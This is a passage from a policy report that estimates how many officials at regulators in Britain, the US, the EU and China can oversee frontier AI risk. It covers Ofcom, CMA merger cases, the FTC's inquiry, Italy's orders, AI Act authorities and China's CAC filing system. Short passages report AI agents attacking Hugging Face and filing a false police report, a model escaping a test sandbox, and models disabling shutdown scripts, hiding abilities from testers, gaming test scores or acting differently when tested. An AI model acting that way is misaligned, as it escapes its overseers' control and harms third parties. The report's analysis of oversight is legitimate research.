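The case for counting dispersed staff seems stronger at the regulators of nuclear sites, power grids, phone networks and banks, because a well-defended target limits what an attacker can do with a frontier model.

Ofcom provides the best evidence that these regulators do supporting work. When Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could make attacks on networks faster and easier, Ofcom worked with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to warn communications companies about what frontier AI meant for their security. Those companies already had legal duties to protect their networks, which Ofcom can enforce. AISI assessed the model, and Ofcom, which had powers AISI lacked, passed the warning to the companies that had to act on it.

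Ofcom was also asking telecoms and digital-infrastructure companies whether its security rules were stopping them from using AI to defend themselves. Changing a rule that delays a network operator from deploying a tool that finds intruders is supporting work too. In June 2026, Ofcom was preparing for new duties over data centres under a cybersecurity bill then before Parliament. Data centres are an unusual target because an intruder might want to steal the models they hold as well as disrupt the centres themselves.

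A search for AI staff at a sector regulator will tend to find the team that helps companies adopt AI and miss the security inspectors. The energy regulator Ofgem, for example, has published guidance on the ethical use of AI, run discussion sessions for companies and consulted on a digital space for testing AI systems, according to Bird & Bird. This work helps energy firms adopt AI responsibly, but little of it bears on an attack on the grid. The work of the officials who check power companies' defences does, but they may not have "AI" in their job titles.

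Ofcom's plan describes eight case studies, on subjects such as deepfakes, broadcasters' use of AI and telecoms customers' experience of chatbots. One is about cybersecurity, and another, on running networks with AI, is partly about resilience. If Ofcom's 60 or so AI and machine-learning specialists split their time equally across the eight, cybersecurity would account for about 7.5 FTE. But the case studies don't record how staff spend their time, and Ofcom wrote them for a government that had asked how regulators were supporting growth, so a range of 5% to 20%, or 3 to 12 FTE, is safer. Any telecoms-security staff outside the 60 would add to that.

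Whole budgets are an even worse guide to AI oversight capacity. The Future of Life Institute lists a $200 million request for 2025 for the US Energy Department office that protects energy infrastructure from cyberattacks, physical attacks and extreme weather. That is 20 times CAISSI's annual appropriation, but it includes work unrelated to AI, such as hardening substations against storms.

The argument for counting the regulators of likely targets is strongest for cyberattacks and weaker for biological attacks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which makes the pathogens harder to steal, but its inspections don't reach an attacker who makes one at home with a model's help. If an AI system escapes human control, protecting targets limits some of the damage but doesn't address the cause. A weighted count should therefore include these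 regulators according to the share of their time they spend on AI-aided attacks.

### Mergers and market inquiries

Competition authorities reach frontier developers through the companies that invest in them. Training a large model takes more money and computing power than most start-ups have, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have taken billions from the big cloud providers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

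To investigate a deal between an investor and a start-up as a merger, the CMA has to show that the investor gained control of the start-up or "material influence" over it, and that the deal passes a size test based on turnover or market share. Bird & Bird count five such investigations since December 2023, and in four of them the CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction.

- Microsoft's investment in Mistral and Alphabet's in Anthropic gave the investors no voting rights and no exclusive hold over the developers, so neither amounted to material influence.
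- Amazon's investment in Anthropic failed the size test, though it might have passed a newer test that Parliament has since introduced.
- Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took 15 months to examine. The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of influence but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy.

The CMA treated only one of the five deals it investigated as a merger: Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection AI, together with the transfer of know-how and intellectual property. It cleared the merger because Inflection had plenty of competitors. None of the investigations depended on whether a model was dangerous, and a dangerous model would not have changed the legal tests.

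Competition regulators can open a market inquiry without a merger to review. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships (O'Brien 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wanted to know whether these ties let dominant firms exert undue influence or gain privileged access. Through such an inquiry, officials can learn in detail who supplies a developer with computing power and on what terms, information that a safety regulator might also want.

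### Whether competition enforcement changes the risk

Competition enforcement could lower catastrophic risk by keeping developers independent of their investors. A developer that relies on one cloud company for both money and chips may struggle to delay a release that the cloud company is waiting for. Having several independent suppliers also makes it less likely that one failure will bring down many services. Ofcom is already monitoring how the sectors it regulates increasingly rely on a few global AI providers.

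It could also raise the risk. More rivals at the frontier means more pressure to release quickly and more developers for a small testing office to follow, which was Caputo's worry about the frontier widening. Competition law could also discourage developers from slowing down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models, a competition lawyer might see rivals agreeing to restrict output. Governments could remove the problem by ordering the delay or granting an exemption, but without either, a developer's lawyers would have reason to advise against even discussing a joint pause.

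The effect so far looks close to zero. The British cases ended with the partnerships intact. Competition law could plausibly do harm by discouraging a joint pause, but that harm comes from the law itself and would remain if the CMA lost half its merger staff. Ordinary merger and market work should therefore count as zero in a weighted total. A few investigators who already know how a developer buys its computing power could be listed in the reserve. Bird & Bird mention an 80-person data, technology and analytics unit at the CMA, but counting all 80 would repeat the mistake of treating Ofcom's data scientists as AI overseers.

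### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

The FTC also protects consumers. On 30 September 2026, a senior official told Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories over the dangers their technology might pose to consumers. The Reuters story, carried by CNA as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, describes the inquiry as the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. It is separate from the 2024 inquiry into partnerships.

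The inquiry came amid a run of incidents that companies had disclosed since July. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and had probed US government websites. An Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. The FTC had taken early steps in the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to a person with knowledge of the matter cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

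On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands. They cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, marketing materials. On 26 October the agency required Anthropic executives to testify and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. The inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that both Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse incidents. By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company.

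The FTC's authority comes from a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company advertises safeguards that it knows don't work, the FTC can act on the false claim as deception. Unfairness is harder to prove. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, dissented two years earlier when the agency penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid, and that the FTC should not punish a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool.

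In September 2026, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for what their agents do. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* quotes him objecting to talk of tools that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". He said the companies' records showed agents following the instructions they were given.

The two positions can be reconciled, because developers gave the instructions in the tests that led to hacks. But together they leave a gap. Ferguson's approach covers a developer whose own agent breaks into another company's network, but it applies less easily to a developer whose customer uses a model to design a pathogen, since that looks more like the Rytr case. It may also miss part of the control problem. Safety researchers worry that an agent told to pass a test can do so by a method nobody intended. Liability would give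 developers a reason to prevent this whether or not the FTC described it as a control problem.

The FTC's inquiry might influence developers before it reaches any finding. According to Infobae, Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market listing papers that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such papers, so this is only modest evidence of the FTC's leverage.

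Ferguson also co-chairs a White House task force that has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Prompt reports would help any agency that supervises developers.

The inquiry does well on two of the five questions: access, since investigators can demand internal safety documents that most regulators never see, and power, since the FTC can take a company to court. It is doubtful on mandate, because protecting consumers from substantial injury could include preventing a catastrophe, but that is not why the FTC is investigating. Time spent examining escaped agents is close to direct work, while time spent on privacy policies or marketing is mostly other AI work. It is fairest to leave the inquiry out of a low estimate and count only the hours spent on incidents in a high one.

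None of the reports gives the size of the team, so the figures here are hypothetical. If 20 people spent half their time on the inquiry for six months, that would be 5 FTE. If incidents took up 40% of the work, the high estimate would rise by 2 FTE. This capacity could also disappear when the inquiry ends, whereas a testing institute's staff keep working on the subject.

Most of the FTC's AI work does not concern frontier models. On 28 October it ordered nine companies to explain within 45 days how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* notes that the orders cover airlines, ride-share firms, food delivery companies and shops, and that the FTC uses the phrase "Super Intelligence" in them for what most people call AI. A search of federal documents for that phrase would therefore find officials who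 are studying pricing.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Data-protection authorities enforce privacy law, and one of them has twice acted within days to restrict a well-known AI service. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, had not told people about the collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT without processing users' data, so it blocked access from Italy, although the Garante had not formally banned the service. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

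The DeepSeek case moved faster. In late January 2025, just after the Chinese company's chatbot became popular worldwide, the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

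The staff who drafted these orders had a legal power they could use at once, so they count among those available within a week if a government needs to interrupt a service. They did not need access to an unreleased model or knowledge of weapons. For an adequacy test, a few lawyers with that legal power may matter more than a large team that can only publish advice.

But both orders rested on privacy law, so the Garante could not have used the same power against a model that was dangerous in other ways. The orders also protected only people in Italy, so they would not have hindered an attacker elsewhere. And DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model, so copies that people ran on their own computers kept working.

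An authority that feared a model for other reasons might look for a privacy breach, and it would often have grounds to allege one. William Malcolm of the UK Information Commissioner's Office told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a model cannot simply delete one person's data, so regulators have to judge which filters and safeguards are good enough. But a privacy order lasts only until the company fixes the privacy problem. OpenAI's changes satisfied Italy's Garante within a month and did not make ChatGPT any less capable. An order used as a pretext might also fail in court.

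As reserve capacity, the power can gain perhaps a few weeks in one country while other authorities decide what to do. The Garante's ordinary AI work, such as checking notices and age limits, counts as "other AI work".

### National authorities under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gave each member state a second set of AI officials. Each state must designate a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that check high-risk AI systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems afterwards. The surveillance authority can request documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. Only the Commission, through the AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

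EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. The European Parliament noted that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27. Some of the other 19 may have had staff at work before they finished the paperwork.

The countries also chose different kinds of body. Spain set up a new agency to supervise AI. Germany's government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates electricity, gas and telecoms. The Netherlands put a unit that coordinates oversight of algorithms inside its data-protection authority. These choices affect what a headcount measures, because all the Spanish agency's staff work on AI, while the German regulator's total includes people who supervise power lines and parcel delivery.

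When the Dutch government set up the unit, it planned a budget rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. At a full cost of €100,000 to €150,000 per person, that would pay for 24 to 36 people if the unit spent all of it on staff. This estimate is based on a planned budget, so the true number could well be lower.

| Authority | Best available figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch algorithm unit | 24 to 36 people | What its planned 2026 budget could pay for |
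| Spanish AI agency | Unknown | |
| German Bundesnetzagentur, AI staff only | Unknown | |
| UK ICO | 9 people | AI governance staff in October 2023 |
| European Data Protection Supervisor's AI unit | Unknown | |

The missing staff numbers mainly affect the broad count. If each of the 27 countries had 20 to 40 people working on the AI Act, Europe's broad total would rise by 540 to 1,080. The narrow count would hardly change, because none of these people could order a developer to change a general-purpose model. A market surveillance authority might be able to take a product built on such a model off its national market, which gives it some reserve capacity of the Italian kind.

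The European Data Protection Supervisor does for the EU's own institutions what these authorities do for their countries. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, the office's head, Wiewiórowski (2026), describes a new AI unit that is separate from his data-protection staff and draws on officers from other units and new recruits. It has mapped the institutions' high-risk AI systems, most of which concern policing, borders, justice and employment. It has also started a pilot for testing AI systems, partly to find out whether it has enough technical staff to run a permanent programme.

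Before the AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, the office asked the institutions to check whether the bans covered any of their systems, and none reported a case. Supervising how a border agency or the EU's personnel offices use AI protects people's rights, but it counts as other AI work.

### What British regulators said about resources

In February 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked three regulators what they needed to oversee AI. All three said the pace of change was a problem, but their answers about money differed.

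Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, expected a small cost-of-living increase in the commission's budget in the coming year, after a decade in which it had stayed flat while the commission's duties grew. The government had said it would talk to regulators about their future needs before its spending review, but it had not spoken to the commission. Stephenson described the case of an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded to go to court without the commission's support. With little money for discrimination cases, which are its main job, the commission has no staff time to spare for frontier risk.

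Breeze said that keeping up was a challenge Ofcom was "resourced to meet". Malcolm said the ICO could always use more money but worked within its budget and set priorities. How the regulators are funded may explain part of the difference. The ICO gets most of its income from fees that organisations pay for handling personal data, as Murray explained to Parliament, while the commission depends on a government grant. The hearing is therefore good evidence of a shortage at the commission, but only weak evidence that all the regulators have one.

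The government has offered little extra money for this work. In 2024 it offered £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. Split equally among the 13 regulators that published plans that spring, this would have come to about £770,000 each, enough to employ seven or eight people for one year at £100,000 per person.

None of the witnesses wanted more staff to test frontier models. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom had no powers over the "upstream layer", meaning model development, and valued its contacts with AISI for that reason. Malcolm accepted that questions remained about how to regulate foundation models but described the ICO's remit as protecting personal data. More money would therefore mostly fund other AI work, unless ministers tied it to something like Ofcom's network security work.

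The ICO has some contact with developers. Its plan for 2025/26 included getting assurances from them that they protect the personal information in their training data. New legislation was about to let it compel witnesses and require a company to commission and pay for a technical report by outside experts. The power to require reports could matter in an emergency because it would give the ICO expertise it doesn't employ, though only for questions about personal data.

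In January 2026 ministers gave the ICO a different priority, asking it to publish a plan for "enabling safe AI-powered innovation". The ICO replied in May (ICO, 2026). Its only clear figure for the size of a team is the nine AI governance staff it reported in 2023. That figure is three years old, so a current count should mark the number as unknown. It should also grade the ICO's work as other AI work and list its power over technical reports in the reserve.

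## China's Cyberspace Administration and the bodies around it

A company normally has to file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. This brings the CAC closer to being able to stop a general-purpose model before release than the American, British or national European regulators described above, none of which can do so. The tests required for filing mostly check whether the service produces political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content. China's oversight staff could therefore number several hundred or almost none, depending on whether content reviewers are counted.

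### One institution with two names

DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), by the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, traces the CAC to the Communist Party's propaganda system. In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up a State Internet Information Office to clean up online content. In 2014 that office merged with the staff of a new party cybersecurity group chaired by Xi Jinping and took its present English name. The party turned the group into a central commission in 2018 and listed the CAC directly under its Central Committee. The same institution now acts as the CAC on state business and as the commission's office on party business. According to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*, its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department.

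An analyst who lists both of the institution's names will probably count the same people twice. Counting its whole staff would also mislead, because laws passed in 2016 and 2021 made the CAC responsible for cybersecurity, data exports and personal information as well as online content.

The CAC can act quickly. In Horsley's main example, it opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi in July 2021, two days after DiDi sold shares in New York. It stopped DiDi from registering new users and soon ordered Chinese app stores to remove its apps. Horsley found it unclear whether the CAC had legal authority for any of this. The CAC proposed rules to cover such share sales only after it had acted, and a year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion without publishing the full decision. A regulator like this could probably pull a dangerous AI service within days, but outsiders would have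 little chance of checking why.

The CAC's local counterparts do much of the routine work. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, describes a campaign in Shanghai against misuse of AI, such as unauthorised face and voice cloning. By June 2025, platforms working under the Shanghai office's guidance had blocked or removed more than 820,000 items and taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline. The companies' own staff presumably did most of that work, so the number of removals is a poor guide to the number of officials.

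### Ministries and the standards committee

A Chinese lawyer told Quartz that neither the United States nor the EU has a single department with authority over the internet comparable to the CAC's. But the CAC has always shared oversight of AI with other bodies. According to the Lowy Institute, it struggled in its early years to control better-resourced bodies such as the propaganda department and the Ministry of Public Security.

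The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and regulates part of it. In August 2025 it took the lead on draft rules for the ethics review of AI research. The draft would send some projects, including work on highly autonomous decision systems, to outside experts for a second review. It builds on trial rules from 2023, on which the science ministry took the lead. The public-security ministry runs the police, and one of its research institutes helps write AI standards. The CAC, the industry ministry and the state economic planner jointly issued a policy on AI agents in May 2026.

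Most of the technical detail comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) places it under the CAC. TC260 isn't a body of full-time inspectors. The preface to its main standard for generative AI lists 41 drafting organisations and more than 80 individual drafters. The organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so a count of everyone who drafted the standard would treat some developers' employees as overseers of their own companies.

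### How a company files a service

The filing system rests on interim measures for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document published in February, set the benchmark for that assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A national standard based on that document, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

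The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. **The company works out which route applies.** Sabio (2026), in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies, explains that a company needs a full filing if it developed, fine-tuned or independently deployed the model. An app that simply calls a model already on file needs only a lighter registration.
2. **The company tests its own service.** It builds lists of forbidden keywords and banks of test questions, runs the tests and keeps the records.
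3. **The company applies through the cyberspace office for its area.**
4. **Officials review the application.** The national CAC completes filings, while local offices complete registrations.
5. **The CAC publishes the result.** The company must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

The fourth step is the least clear. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice on filings completed in September and October, mentions work with other departments but doesn't specify who tests a service for the government or whether anyone repeats the company's tests. The standard is also a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so officials could hand the testing to a laboratory. An analyst therefore can't assume that every filing involved a government tester.

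In practice, filing works more like a licence than a notification. In 2025 the CAC's national campaign against AI misuse targeted services that had not filed. Registration is easier than filing because it normally avoids a full review of how the underlying model was trained (Sabio, 2026, *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*).

The standard sets these minimum sizes and pass marks.

| What the tester checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
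|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable on each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

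Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update every week, and refresh the question banks every month. The bank of questions that a model should answer covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

As the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions points out, this standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its role in filings still gives companies a strong reason to follow it. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it unclear how far the government could enforce the stricter parts, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

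### What the 31 risks cover

One appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and another sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Share of list | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism or obscenity | 8 | 26% | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 29% | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | 16% | 100 |
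| Harm to other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation | 7 | 23% | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 6% | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | **100%** | **1,130** |

About a quarter of the risks therefore concern political or plainly prohibited content. The share rises to 94% if "unlawful" covers everything the standard classes as "illegal and unhealthy information", namely the first 29 risks. The list does not name weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control as risks.

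Four of the risks, or 13% of the list at most, might still cover a question about weapons: endangering national security, promoting terrorism, other content that the law prohibits, and endangering someone's health. A company could fill all four categories without asking how to make a nerve agent. It could also add weapons questions, because the minimums account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions.

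The pass marks would be too loose for catastrophic risks even if the list named them. Suppose the standard added a weapons category with the usual 50 questions in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 25 and acceptable answers to everything else would score 97.5% and pass easily. The refusal test has the same weakness. A category with 20 of the 500 questions would supply about 12 in a sample of 300, and a model that answered those 12 but refused all the others would still have a refusal rate of 96%.

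These averages make sense for content that is harmful in volume, such as insults or false rumours, but a single correct answer about a pathogen could do more harm than a thousand rude answers.

The standard's cybersecurity rules require companies to look for hidden backdoors in their models, check their software for weaknesses, watch for malicious inputs and keep training systems separate from the systems that serve users. These measures protect the service from attackers but don't test whether the model could help someone attack a hospital or a power station.

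### Where catastrophic risk appears

Chinese officials have written about catastrophic risk elsewhere, mostly in documents with less force. In September 2024 TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework already included the risk that a future AI might copy itself, obtain outside resources and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published in The Standard in September 2026.

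TC260 went further in version 2.0, released in September 2025. According to Sheehan and Singer, it warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and suggested excluding sensitive data on these subjects from training. To guard against loss of control, it proposed circuit breakers for extreme situations. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

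Binding law has changed less. An October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article that supports AI development and stresses ethics and risk monitoring and assessment. Mondaq's summary mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. TC260's September 2025 emergency guide is more specific. Its examples of serious incidents include grave breaches of socialist core values and large data leaks. The guide asks providers to report some of these incidents to the authorities immediately, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users.

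In 2026, agents became the main concern. The May policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

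TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed two weeks later. It calls for research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. One passage describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers or broke into outside systems to raise a test score. Another covers agents that devise and carry out cyberattacks without being told to. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, says that the framework sorts risks into five grades and would have a person approve an agent's high-risk operations.

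The framework also covers biased data, errors in robots' perception, and foreign export controls, which it treats as a danger to the AI supply chain, so not everyone who works on it is working on catastrophic risks.

| Document | Force | Catastrophic risks it names | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Guidance | Weapons, loss of control | Names them and suggests safeguards |
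| Cybersecurity Law revision (October 2025) | Binding | AI risk in general | Stresses monitoring and assessment |
| Generative AI standard (November 2025) | Recommended, and used in filings | None | Tests content, with pass marks |
| Agent policy (May 2026) | Policy with duties for developers | Loss of control | Requires safeguards, but how officials check them is unknown |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Loss of control, autonomous cyberattack | Names them and gives guidance |
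| Agent safety standard | Mandatory once adopted | Unknown | Still in draft |

The tests with published pass marks cover content, while the clearest statements about catastrophic risk appear in guidance. An analyst who used the frameworks alone to count China's staff working on catastrophic risk would be assuming that people test for the dangers named in them.

That gap may close quickly. TC260 drafted a plan for new standards four months after the first framework, and rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force by September 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States. They also note that concern about political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that priority to change.

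### State laboratories and the safety association

China has no single testing institute like Britain's. Its nearest counterpart in international meetings is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in public in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and so far it has mainly represented Chinese AI safety work abroad. It isn't a regulator and can't order a developer to change a model.

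A count should list researchers from the association's member organizations under their employers, because a separate figure for the association would probably count many of them twice. Drafting work also creates a risk of double counting. A Wang Yingchun is listed among the drafters of the generative AI standard, and is very likely the Shanghai researcher who later explained Framework 2.0 to the public.

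Some technical bodies are closer to the state than the universities. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, is under the CAC and helped draft the standard. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's own data and technology support centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the bodies that worked on Framework 3.0. These are the most obvious places to look for government staff with technical skills, but the number of those staff who work on AI is unknown.

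State funding alone doesn't make a researcher an overseer. A university report, such as one by Tsinghua CISS that sets out definitions of loss of control, can help officials decide what to test, and it counts as supporting work if it reaches them. But the Shanghai laboratory also builds AI models, and anyone there who makes a model more capable is doing development work.

The state laboratories matter because outside testers can find problems that a content test would miss. In August 2026, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AISI. A bank of questions can't reveal such a failure because it tests a model's answers, not its actions with real tools. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind America's, though they expected it to grow.

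### Estimating staff from filings

This count should list the CAC's AI headcount as "unknown", both at the centre and in the provinces. When Horsley wrote in 2022, the CAC published its leaders' names and short biographies but not its structure, staffing plan or budget. At least one local office published an annual report on open government, so provincial records may be a better place to start looking.

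Filings give a rough alternative. The CAC reports them every two months on its website, and its notices are also carried by TMTPost (*国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) and Yicai (*国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |
| **Six months** | **377** | **425** |

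At that pace, a full year would bring 754 filings and 850 registrations. Converting them into FTE requires an estimate of how long officials work on each one. A company's waiting time is a poor guide, since an application can spend four months in a queue and get only ten days of work. The working times below are guesses and include any testing done for the government.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
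|---|---|---|---|
| Working days per filing | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Working days per registration | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Extra work on failed or repeated applications | None | 50% | 100% |
| Working days in one person's year | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| **Staff needed** | **20 FTE** | **115 FTE** | **467 FTE** |

In the middle case, 754 filings at 20 days each take 15,080 days, and 850 registrations at three days each take 2,550. The notices count only successful applications, so adding 50% for failed and repeated ones brings the total to 26,445 days, or 115 people working full time.

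The estimate of 20 to 467 FTE depends mostly on the time per filing, and one reliable figure for that would improve it more than another year of filing totals. The estimate covers only the work of approving services, not enforcement campaigns, monitoring after launch or drafting rules, so the CAC's total AI staff is probably larger than the number who handle filings.

Knowing how many review staff Shanghai has would help to check the range. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) gives the city's total at the start of August. The 211 services were about a fifth of the national total if they are full filings, or about a third if they are registrations. Multiplying Shanghai's review staff by five or three, respectively, would give a rough figure for local offices across the country, though not for the CAC's headquarters.

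Very little of this time goes to frontier models. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the filing totals do not count models or companies, and registered apps include a dictionary, a hospital's wellbeing assistant and a customer-service agent. If ten leading developers each filed two services a year, those 20 filings would take 2.6 FTE in the middle case and about 10 in the high case. That time would count as work on catastrophic risk only if reviewers looked for dangerous abilities, which the standard doesn't require. A weighted count should therefore include between zero and 10 FTE for filings, and zero is better supported.

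### Could content review be turned to other risks?

The argument for counting the reviewers is that the hardest part of supervision already exists. Companies must apply to the government before a public launch, officials know how to process applications, and a new edition of the standard could add questions about weapons. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. The ability to make companies wait is very valuable because American and British testers have had to rely on voluntary agreements.

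Part of the case against is that a reviewer who can recognise a banned political slogan can't necessarily tell whether instructions for growing a virus would work. A question bank also tests the finished service, which often has filters around the model, but an attacker might obtain the weights and remove the filters. Refusing a service wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded, as with Italy's order against DeepSeek. Framework 3.0 itself describes models that change their behaviour when they detect a test.

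A larger gap concerns internal work. Sabio notes that the filing rules generally do not cover internal research or AI systems used only by a company's own employees. A developer could therefore run a powerful agent internally, where it might escape control, without filing anything. Adding questions to the standard would not change this unless the legislature or the CAC first extended the rules to internal use.

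China's leaders may also prefer not to use the power in this way. They want AI used throughout the economy, and Sheehan and Singer found that the leaders gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice. The CAC held up consumer products in 2023 while it wrote rules, but those delays don't show that it would hold back a leading developer's most important model because of a danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

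The power to delay a launch is much easier to apply to new safety risks than the reviewers' skills are. Officials who can refuse a filing or order an app offline count as reserve capacity, and they could probably act within days against a public service in China. Most content reviewers fall under other AI work. A few could handle paperwork for a new safety test, but running it would require biologists, security specialists and engineers who can run agents in a realistic environment. If CNCERT or another state laboratory has such people and regularly tests frontier models for the CAC, their time counts as direct work, and China's narrow count would rise without any new filings.

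## Defence, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies

In the United States, many of the people best able to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network work for defence, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and few other officials have their skills. These agencies are also the hardest to classify, because the number of experts is often secret and many of their AI staff build or buy AI rather than overseeing it.

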